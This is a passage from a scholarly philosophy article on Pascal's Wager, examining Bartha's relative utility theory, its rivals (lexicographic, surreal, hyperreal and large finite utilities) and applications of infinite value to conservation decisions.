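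| Relative to salvation, from damnation | Harsh god (0.001) | Benign god (0.3) | No god (0.699) | Expected relative utility | Total if e = 1 | Total if e = 0.5 | Total if e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for the harsh god | 1 | e | e | 0.001 + 0.999e | 1 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Wager for the benign god | 0 | 1 | e | 0.3 + 0.699e | 0.999 | 0.6495 | 0.3 |
| Wager for neither | 0 | e | e | 0.999e | 0.999 | 0.4995 | 0 |

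The harsh god is the better bet only if e is above about 0.997. Bartha assumes the postulate here and concludes that "Nice gods finish last!" With e = 1, a wager's score is the probability of staying out of hell, so a 0.3 chance of heaven adds nothing to it. At lower values of e, the benign god is easily the better bet, despite the threat of hell. If the benign god saved everybody, however, the harsh god would be the better bet at every value of e, since nobody would gain anything by wagering for the benign one.

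The postulate also has an awkward consequence when combined with X-theology. Suppose God has a probability of 0.3 and does not damn unbelievers, while X-theology has a probability of 0.001. If e = 1, atheists score 1, because they cannot end up in hell, and theists score 0.999. Atheists score higher for any positive probability of X-theology, so the postulate supports the ambitious objection that Duncan rejected. A Pascalian can avoid this result by giving up the postulate or by assuming that God also damns unbelievers, in which case theists still score 0.999 and atheists only 0.7.

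Bartha admits in a note that hells of different grades are a problem for the postulate. If each hell in a series is infinitely worse than the one above, the postulate gives an upper hell a utility of 1 relative to paradise, measured from the lowest hell. A person would then prefer the upper hell for certain to a gamble that gives paradise with probability 0.999999 and the lowest hell otherwise. Bartha suggests that his approach works best when the infinite jumps in value go upwards.

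### Breaking ties

Relative to damnation, many different outcomes have the value 1, so ties become common. In Bartha's example, Argle damns his own followers and saves everyone else, while Bargle saves only his own followers and damns nobody. Under the postulate, wagering for Bargle and wagering for neither god both score 1, even though Bargle's followers also go to heaven if Bargle exists.

Bartha's second step for ties settles this case. Wagering for Argle is dominated, so it is removed. Nobody can then be damned, and the base-point moves up to an earthly life. If Argle has a probability of 0.03 and Bargle 0.01, wagering for Bargle scores 0.04 and wagering for neither scores 0.03.

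The step fails, as it did for the two religious orders, when two equally probable jealous gods ask for different earthly sacrifices. Suppose each god has a probability of 0.1 and both heavens are equally good. If the chosen god does not exist, the person has an earthly life worth 8 after wagering for the first god and 5 after wagering for the second. The first wager is better, but both score 0.1. Neither dominates the other, because each does better if its own god exists, and no earthly base-point separates them.

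Bartha's definitions allow a comparison if the base-point is itself a gamble, though he does not discuss this case. Let Z* give salvation with probability 0.1 and an earthly life worth 0 otherwise. A mixture that gives the first wager with probability k and Z* otherwise still has a 0.1 chance of salvation, and its earthly part is worth 8k. It is exactly as good as the second wager when 8k = 5, so k = 0.625. Measured from Z*, the first wager is therefore 1/0.625 = 1.6 times as good as the second.

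This calculation compares two whole acts. It cannot be part of Bartha's matrix test, because that test requires a base-point no better than any outcome in the table. Z* is better than both earthly lives, since it includes a chance of salvation. Breaking the tie this way requires going back to the preferences between gambles from which the matrix came.

### Probabilities that evolve

Pascal's advice is to act in ways that encourage belief, so a person who follows it may not keep the same probabilities. In Bartha (2012), in *Many gods, many wagers*, and again in Bartha (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions. He adapts replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which types that do better than average become more common. Here the competitors are beliefs about which god exists. Oppy gives the rule:

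new pᵢ = pᵢ × U(Wᵢ) / Û.

In this formula, pᵢ is the current probability of possibility i, and U(Wᵢ) is the expected relative utility of wagering on that possibility. Û is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities.

Suppose a person gives a jealous god and a very nice god a probability of 0.5 each. Wagering for the jealous god scores 1, because both gods reward it, and wagering for the very nice god scores 0.5. The average is 0.75, so the jealous god's probability rises to 0.5 × 1/0.75, or about 0.67. Repeating the calculation raises it to 0.86, then 0.98, and it approaches 1.

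A set of probabilities that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Certainty that the very nice god exists is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because even the slightest probability of the jealous god will grow. Bartha accepts only strongly stable probabilities, which return to the same equilibrium after any small disturbance, including the introduction of a new god. Certainty that a jealous god exists is strongly stable. If that god's probability is 0.99, wagering for it scores at least 0.99, while no other wager can score more than 0.01.

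Every jealous god meets the requirement for the same reason, so it gives no grounds for choosing between them. If two jealous gods start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first god's probability rises to about 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the second god's probability would rise instead. Sober found that the outcome also depends on the starting point in a model where belief in God and beliefs about what God rewards both evolve. Bartha's model therefore weakens the threat from nice and perverse gods, but Diderot's imam can still start from different probabilities and become certain of a different god.

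The rule can also change beliefs abruptly. If the only possibilities are Pascal's God, with probability 0.001, and no god, then wagering against God scores 0, so a single update raises God's probability to 1. Bartha regards the exact rule as unimportant, because many similar rules give similar results, though a gentler one could take longer to reach them. But all of them let rewards change a person's beliefs without new evidence. Bartha acknowledges that his reply to the many-gods objection assumes that such changes can be justified.

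Bartha was also unsure whether other kinds of god could belong to a strongly stable equilibrium, and allowed that a "remnant of the many-gods objection" might survive. Oppy proposes a jealous cartel, a group of gods who each reward the followers of any member. Suppose a lone jealous god has a probability of 0.4 and two cartel gods have 0.3 each. Wagering for either cartel god scores 0.6, and repeated updating leaves the cartel gods with 0.5 each and the lone god with 0. This equilibrium fails Bartha's test for strong stability, because if a little probability shifts from one cartel god to the other, it doesn't shift back. Oppy sees no reason to count this against the equilibrium, since a follower of either god is saved if either exists.

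Oppy's other example is a god who rewards virtuous people for refusing to wager at all. The update rule compares wagers on the various possibilities, so it does not apply to a reward for not wagering.

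## Rival theories of infinite value and the objections to Bartha's

Relative utility is one of several ways to let salvation outweigh every earthly good without making a coin toss over whether to wager as good as wagering outright. The table below applies five of them to the earlier example, in which the probability that God exists is 0.001 and the earthly outcomes are worth 2, 5 and 10. Earthly amounts are rounded.

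| Value of salvation | Wager for God | Toss a coin | Wager against God |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard of comparison (relative utility) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| (1, 0) (lexicographic utility) | (0.001, 2.0) | (0.0005, 6.0) | (0, 10.0) |
| ω (surreal number) | 0.001ω + 2.0 | 0.0005ω + 6.0 | 10.0 |
| H (infinite hyperreal number) | 0.001H + 2.0 | 0.0005H + 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 (large finite number) | 1,002.0 | 506.0 | 10.0 |

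All five rank the acts in the same order, so the choice between them depends on other considerations.

### The case for each rival

A lexicographic utility is a list of numbers compared in order of importance, with later entries used only to break ties. Here the first entry measures heavenly goods and the second measures earthly goods, which the matrix relative to salvation does not register. When two equally probable gods left their disappointed followers with lives worth 8 and 5, both wagers scored 0.1 in the matrix. Their lexicographic utilities are (0.1, 7.2) and (0.1, 4.5), so the first wager is better. Bartha objects that we cannot interpret such lists through preferences between gambles as directly as we can ordinary utilities, and that the rule of maximizing them needs its own justification. However, Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that lexicographic utilities, sometimes with infinitely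 many entries, can represent any preferences that meet the standard conditions other than continuity.

Surreal numbers, introduced by the mathematician John Conway, include infinite and infinitesimal quantities that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Each outcome has a single value, and the ordinary formula for expected utility still works. The two gods just mentioned offer expected utilities of 0.1ω + 7.2 and 0.1ω + 4.5, so this approach also preserves the finite difference between them. Hájek proposed this version of the wager in 2003 without supplying an expected utility theorem for it. Bartha thought that one might be provable if probabilities could be surreal too. Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio have since developed a decision theory with surreal numbers.

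Herzberg has proved an expected utility theorem for the hyperreal numbers, which also extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones. His theorem restores a form of continuity by allowing hyperreal probabilities. On Hájek and Jackson's probability dial, no ordinary chance of salvation was worth exactly $1. But if salvation is worth H times as much as a dollar, where H is an infinite hyperreal, a chance of 1/H is worth exactly $1. The theorem requires a person to have preferences between gambles with infinitesimal chances, and these preferences must be definable in a technical sense. It doesn't require anyone to assign an infinitesimal probability to God's existence.

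Hájek had objected that it is arbitrary to choose one infinite number over another as the utility of salvation. Herzberg replies that the choice is like choosing a unit, since every utility scale can be rescaled. This is only partly right, because the scale is fixed once $0 has a utility of 0 and $1 a utility of 1. The infinite utilities H and 2H rank gambles with ordinary probabilities the same way, so the choice between them doesn't matter there, but the rankings can differ when probabilities are infinitesimal. A 1/H chance of salvation is worth $1 if salvation has utility H and $2 if it has utility 2H, and it is hard to see why a person would prefer one answer to the other.

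Large finite utilities avoid these difficulties, because all five standard conditions hold and the original theorem applies. In Hájek's version, a large enough reward can persuade even the most sceptical person in Pascal's audience. Hájek and Jackson also suggest that the value of salvation could be imprecise, covering a range from some large number upwards. But for any particular finite value, a more sceptical person could still refuse. If a life of wagering is worth 10, a life without it 50, and salvation a billion, wagering has the higher expected value only if the probability that God exists is above about 4 in 100 million.

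### Is salvation unsurpassable?

As Hájek objected, each rival theory allows a value higher than salvation's. A defender could reply that no possible outcome has such a value. Bartha calls this "practical" unsurpassability and, like Hájek, rejects it as an arbitrary limit. He maintains that ratios avoid the problem because they give salvation no value of its own that another value could exceed. Salvation's utility relative to an earthly life is ∞, and no relative utility is larger.

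However, the conditions of Theorem 6 allow an outcome better than salvation. Like Bargle's heaven, such an outcome would become the new standard of comparison, and the value of ordinary salvation could fall below 1. Salvation is unsurpassable only if we assume that the person ranks nothing above it. This is very close to the practical unsurpassability that Bartha rejects in other theories. He allows in a note that God's happiness might be infinitely great relative to human salvation, and says that salvation need only be the best thing for humans.

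Bartha considers a critic who asks what rules out an endless series of ever better rewards. He answers that relative utilities are neutral about how many levels of reward there are, so we can consistently suppose that salvation is the highest. Someone who uses surreal numbers can consistently suppose this too. According to Hájek and Jackson, Sylvia Wenmackers has argued that larger numbers on a utility scale may not correspond to any possible rewards. Her argument supports using the surreal number ω as the utility of salvation as much as it supports using Bartha's ratios.

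Bartha does better with the formal part of Hájek's dilemma. For someone who prefers a comfortable route to salvation but would not risk salvation for the comfort, the comfortable and hard routes have a relative utility of exactly 1, while a half chance of salvation has a relative utility of ½. Adding a finite good therefore leaves the value unchanged, while halving the probability halves it. Hájek thought this combination impossible. The argument against it went from 2S = S to S = ½S, but if salvation is the best outcome, nothing has the value 2S. Still, this person prefers the comfortable route, so a value can be reflexive under addition without being unsurpassable.

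Bartha also claimed that a one-place utility function, which gives each outcome its own value, could not make salvation the best possible outcome without making the wager invalid. Herzberg constructed a scale that can. It contains the real numbers and, for every q above 0 and up to 1, an infinite value qI. Salvation has the value I, and the scale has three main rules:

- Every qI is greater than every real number, and qI is greater than rI if q is greater than r.
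- Adding a real number to qI leaves it unchanged.
- A gamble that gives qI with probability r and a real number otherwise is worth rqI.

So I + 1 equals I, but a half chance of I is worth only ½I. The sum I + I is undefined, which again blocks the argument from doubling. In the example at the start of this section, wagering for God is worth 0.001I, tossing a coin is worth 0.0005I, and wagering against God is worth about 10. The multiples of I are the same as Bartha's relative utilities, and the scale can also represent differences between earthly lives.

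But Herzberg's expected utility theorem for this scale holds only if the person is indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation. Otherwise the scale would violate the better-prizes condition, because it assigns ½I to a half chance of salvation whether the alternative is a bleak life or a happy one. Bartha's theory avoids this problem because equal scores in his matrix do not imply indifference.

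Herzberg defends the condition on theological grounds. A wagerer may believe that God leaves unbelievers as well off as they would be without him, and that the peace and fellowship of a religious life make up for its sacrifices. Anyone who values the earthly lives at 2, 5 and 10 does not meet the condition. People who do meet it don't need infinite value, because the simplest version of the theorem assumes ordinary continuity. We could represent the same preferences by giving salvation a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The scale refutes Bartha's general claim about one-place functions, but the theorem justifies its use only for people whose preferences ordinary utilities can already represent. Herzberg favours the hyperreal version.

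He also doubts that salvation should be unsurpassable. A saved person would surely be happier if the people they love were saved too, and the New Testament describes a hierarchy in heaven. Jackson and Rogers would also give up unsurpassability, but they compare heavens in another way. They assume that a finite being can enjoy only finite happiness at any moment, and they compare the totals over longer and longer periods. A heaven with 100 units of happiness a day is 100 times as good as one with a single unit. If the better heaven has a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.03, the expected amounts per day are 1 and 0.03, so the better heaven is the better bet. In Bartha's terms, this sets r at 100, whereas Bartha leaves r to the person's preferences and recommends 1. The method works only if each heaven's happiness settles into a steady rate or a repeating pattern.

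In 2018, Hájek proposed a valid version of the wager in which salvation is still the best thing possible. As Hájek and Jackson report, this version gives damnation a utility of −∞. If wagering for God removes all risk of damnation, it is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, since tails would leave some risk. But Pascal's remark that God's justice is less vast than his mercy counts against an infinite punishment.

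### Infinitesimal probabilities and infinite games

Bartha allows only real-valued probabilities, partly for simplicity and partly to stay faithful to Pascal. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy calls Bartha's theory the best treatment of infinity available to the wager's supporters, but he objects to this restriction. He argues that if a utility can be so large that adding to it makes no difference, a probability can be so small that removing part of it makes no difference. Suppose God's existence has such a probability, ε. Then "God exists and the coin lands heads" also has probability ε, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering outright.

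This version of the coin toss depends on infinitesimals that do not shrink when halved. With hyperreal infinitesimals, which do shrink, the coin toss scores only ε/2. But hyperreal infinitesimals create another problem for Bartha's matrix. Suppose salvation is worth H and God's probability is 1/H. Wagering for God is then worth about 1 + 2 = 3, and wagering against is worth about 10, so the person should refuse. If earthly outcomes have a value of 0 relative to salvation, the matrix gives wagering 1/H and refusing 0, which reverses the answer. To correct the matrix, we would have to replace the zeros with 2/H, 5/H and 10/H. Salvation would then have a particular infinite utility relative to each earthly life, and Bartha's theory would lose much of its advantage in simplicity over Herzberg's.

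Philosophers dispute whether anyone needs infinitesimal probabilities. Wenmackers and Leon Horsten have defended the idea of a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, in which each ticket would have an infinitesimal chance. Oppy doubts that such a lottery is possible. His own case for infinitesimals relies mainly on the possibility of uncountably many gods.

Bartha's test for the best act also assumes finitely many acts and states. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The game has no largest prize, so the test has no standard of comparison.

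Mark Colyvan designed relative expectation theory in 2008 for games such as the St Petersburg game. It compares acts by differences in utility, whereas Bartha uses ratios. To compare two acts, we subtract one act's payoff from the other's in each state, multiply by that state's probability, and add the results. Suppose another game always pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game. Both have infinite expected value, but the difference is 1 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1, so the higher-paying game is better.

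Colyvan's method works less well for infinite prizes. If God exists and the coin lands heads, the person who tossed it and the person who wagered outright are both saved, and the difference between their utilities is ∞ − ∞. If we stipulate that identical outcomes differ by 0, the outright wager is better. Bartha's ratios easily handle the case of two jealous gods, but in Colyvan's method the difference is ∞ if one god exists and −∞ if the other does, so the sum of the differences is undefined.

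### Infinite value outside religion

Bartha suggests that relative utilities could also represent moral prohibitions and other cases in which people refuse to trade one good for another. In one of his examples, a highwayman robs Alex, who can flee or co-operate. A murderous robber will kill Alex unless Alex flees and the robber is too unfit to catch him. Any other robber will leave Alex unharmed if he co-operates but injure him if he flees and is caught. Measured from a violent death, every outcome in which Alex survives has the value 1, so Bartha concludes that Alex should flee whatever the probabilities. This is hard to accept when murder is very unlikely. Suppose one robber in a million is murderous and half of all robbers are fit. Fleeing then raises Alex's chance of survival by one in two million but gives him a chance of injury of about one half, so many people would reasonably hand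 over their money.

Some writers have also given parts of the natural environment infinite value, so that no economic gain could justify destroying them. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010), in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, argue that this would severely hamper conservation decisions, because protecting a large area of habitat would be no better than protecting a small one, and a high chance of saving a species would be no better than a low one. They add that people don't behave as if anything had infinite value, since most would not give up their lifetime earnings to save an endangered species.

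DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, builds on joint work with Bartha to reply that relative infinite value avoids the problems of size and probability. Critical natural capital means the parts of the environment that people need to survive. Suppose the ozone layer has a 0.95 chance of being destroyed if we do nothing and a 0.01 chance if we intervene. If its destruction has a utility of −∞, both acts have an expected utility of −∞. But if we measure both acts relative to an intact ozone layer, from a base-point worse than its destruction, an intact layer has the value 1 and a destroyed one 0. Doing nothing then scores 0.05 and intervening 0.99.

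Distinguishing outcomes by size requires a change of base-point. Saving half of the ozone layer and saving all of it have a relative utility of 1 when measured from its destruction. DesRoches separates them by measuring from an outcome in which a quarter of it survives. He also uses gambles as base-points, as in the earlier comparison of two gods who asked for different sacrifices. Suppose two climate policies each carry a 10% risk of unchecked warming. Otherwise, the first avoids climate change and the second substantially mitigates it. The base-point can be a gamble with the same 10% risk and slight mitigation otherwise, so that the shared risk cancels out. If slight mitigation is worth 0, substantial mitigation 0.8 and complete avoidance 1, the first policy is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as good as the second, measured from this base-point.

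Colyvan and colleagues had also criticized lexicographic rankings, which they describe as a form of relative infinite value. They object that if saving two species ranks in a higher class than saving one, even a minute chance of saving two is better than saving one for certain. Bartha's theory can avoid this result. Under the Parallax Postulate, if saving one species is infinitely better than any financial gain, saving two has a relative utility of 1 to saving one, measured from a base-point where both are lost. A minute chance of saving both is then worse than saving one for certain.

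Their more general objection is that trade-offs between all outcomes must be possible. This is the continuity condition, and relative infinite value arises only where it fails. Suppose a ruinously expensive programme would reduce the risk to the ozone layer from 0.01 to 0.009999. If any life with an ozone layer has the value 1, however poor that life is, the programme scores 0.990001 and doing without it scores 0.99. The programme would then be the better choice however much poverty it caused. DesRoches makes this preference more plausible by limiting infinite value to what human survival depends on. But Colyvan and colleagues point out that people routinely trade safety for convenience and profit, even when lives are at stake.
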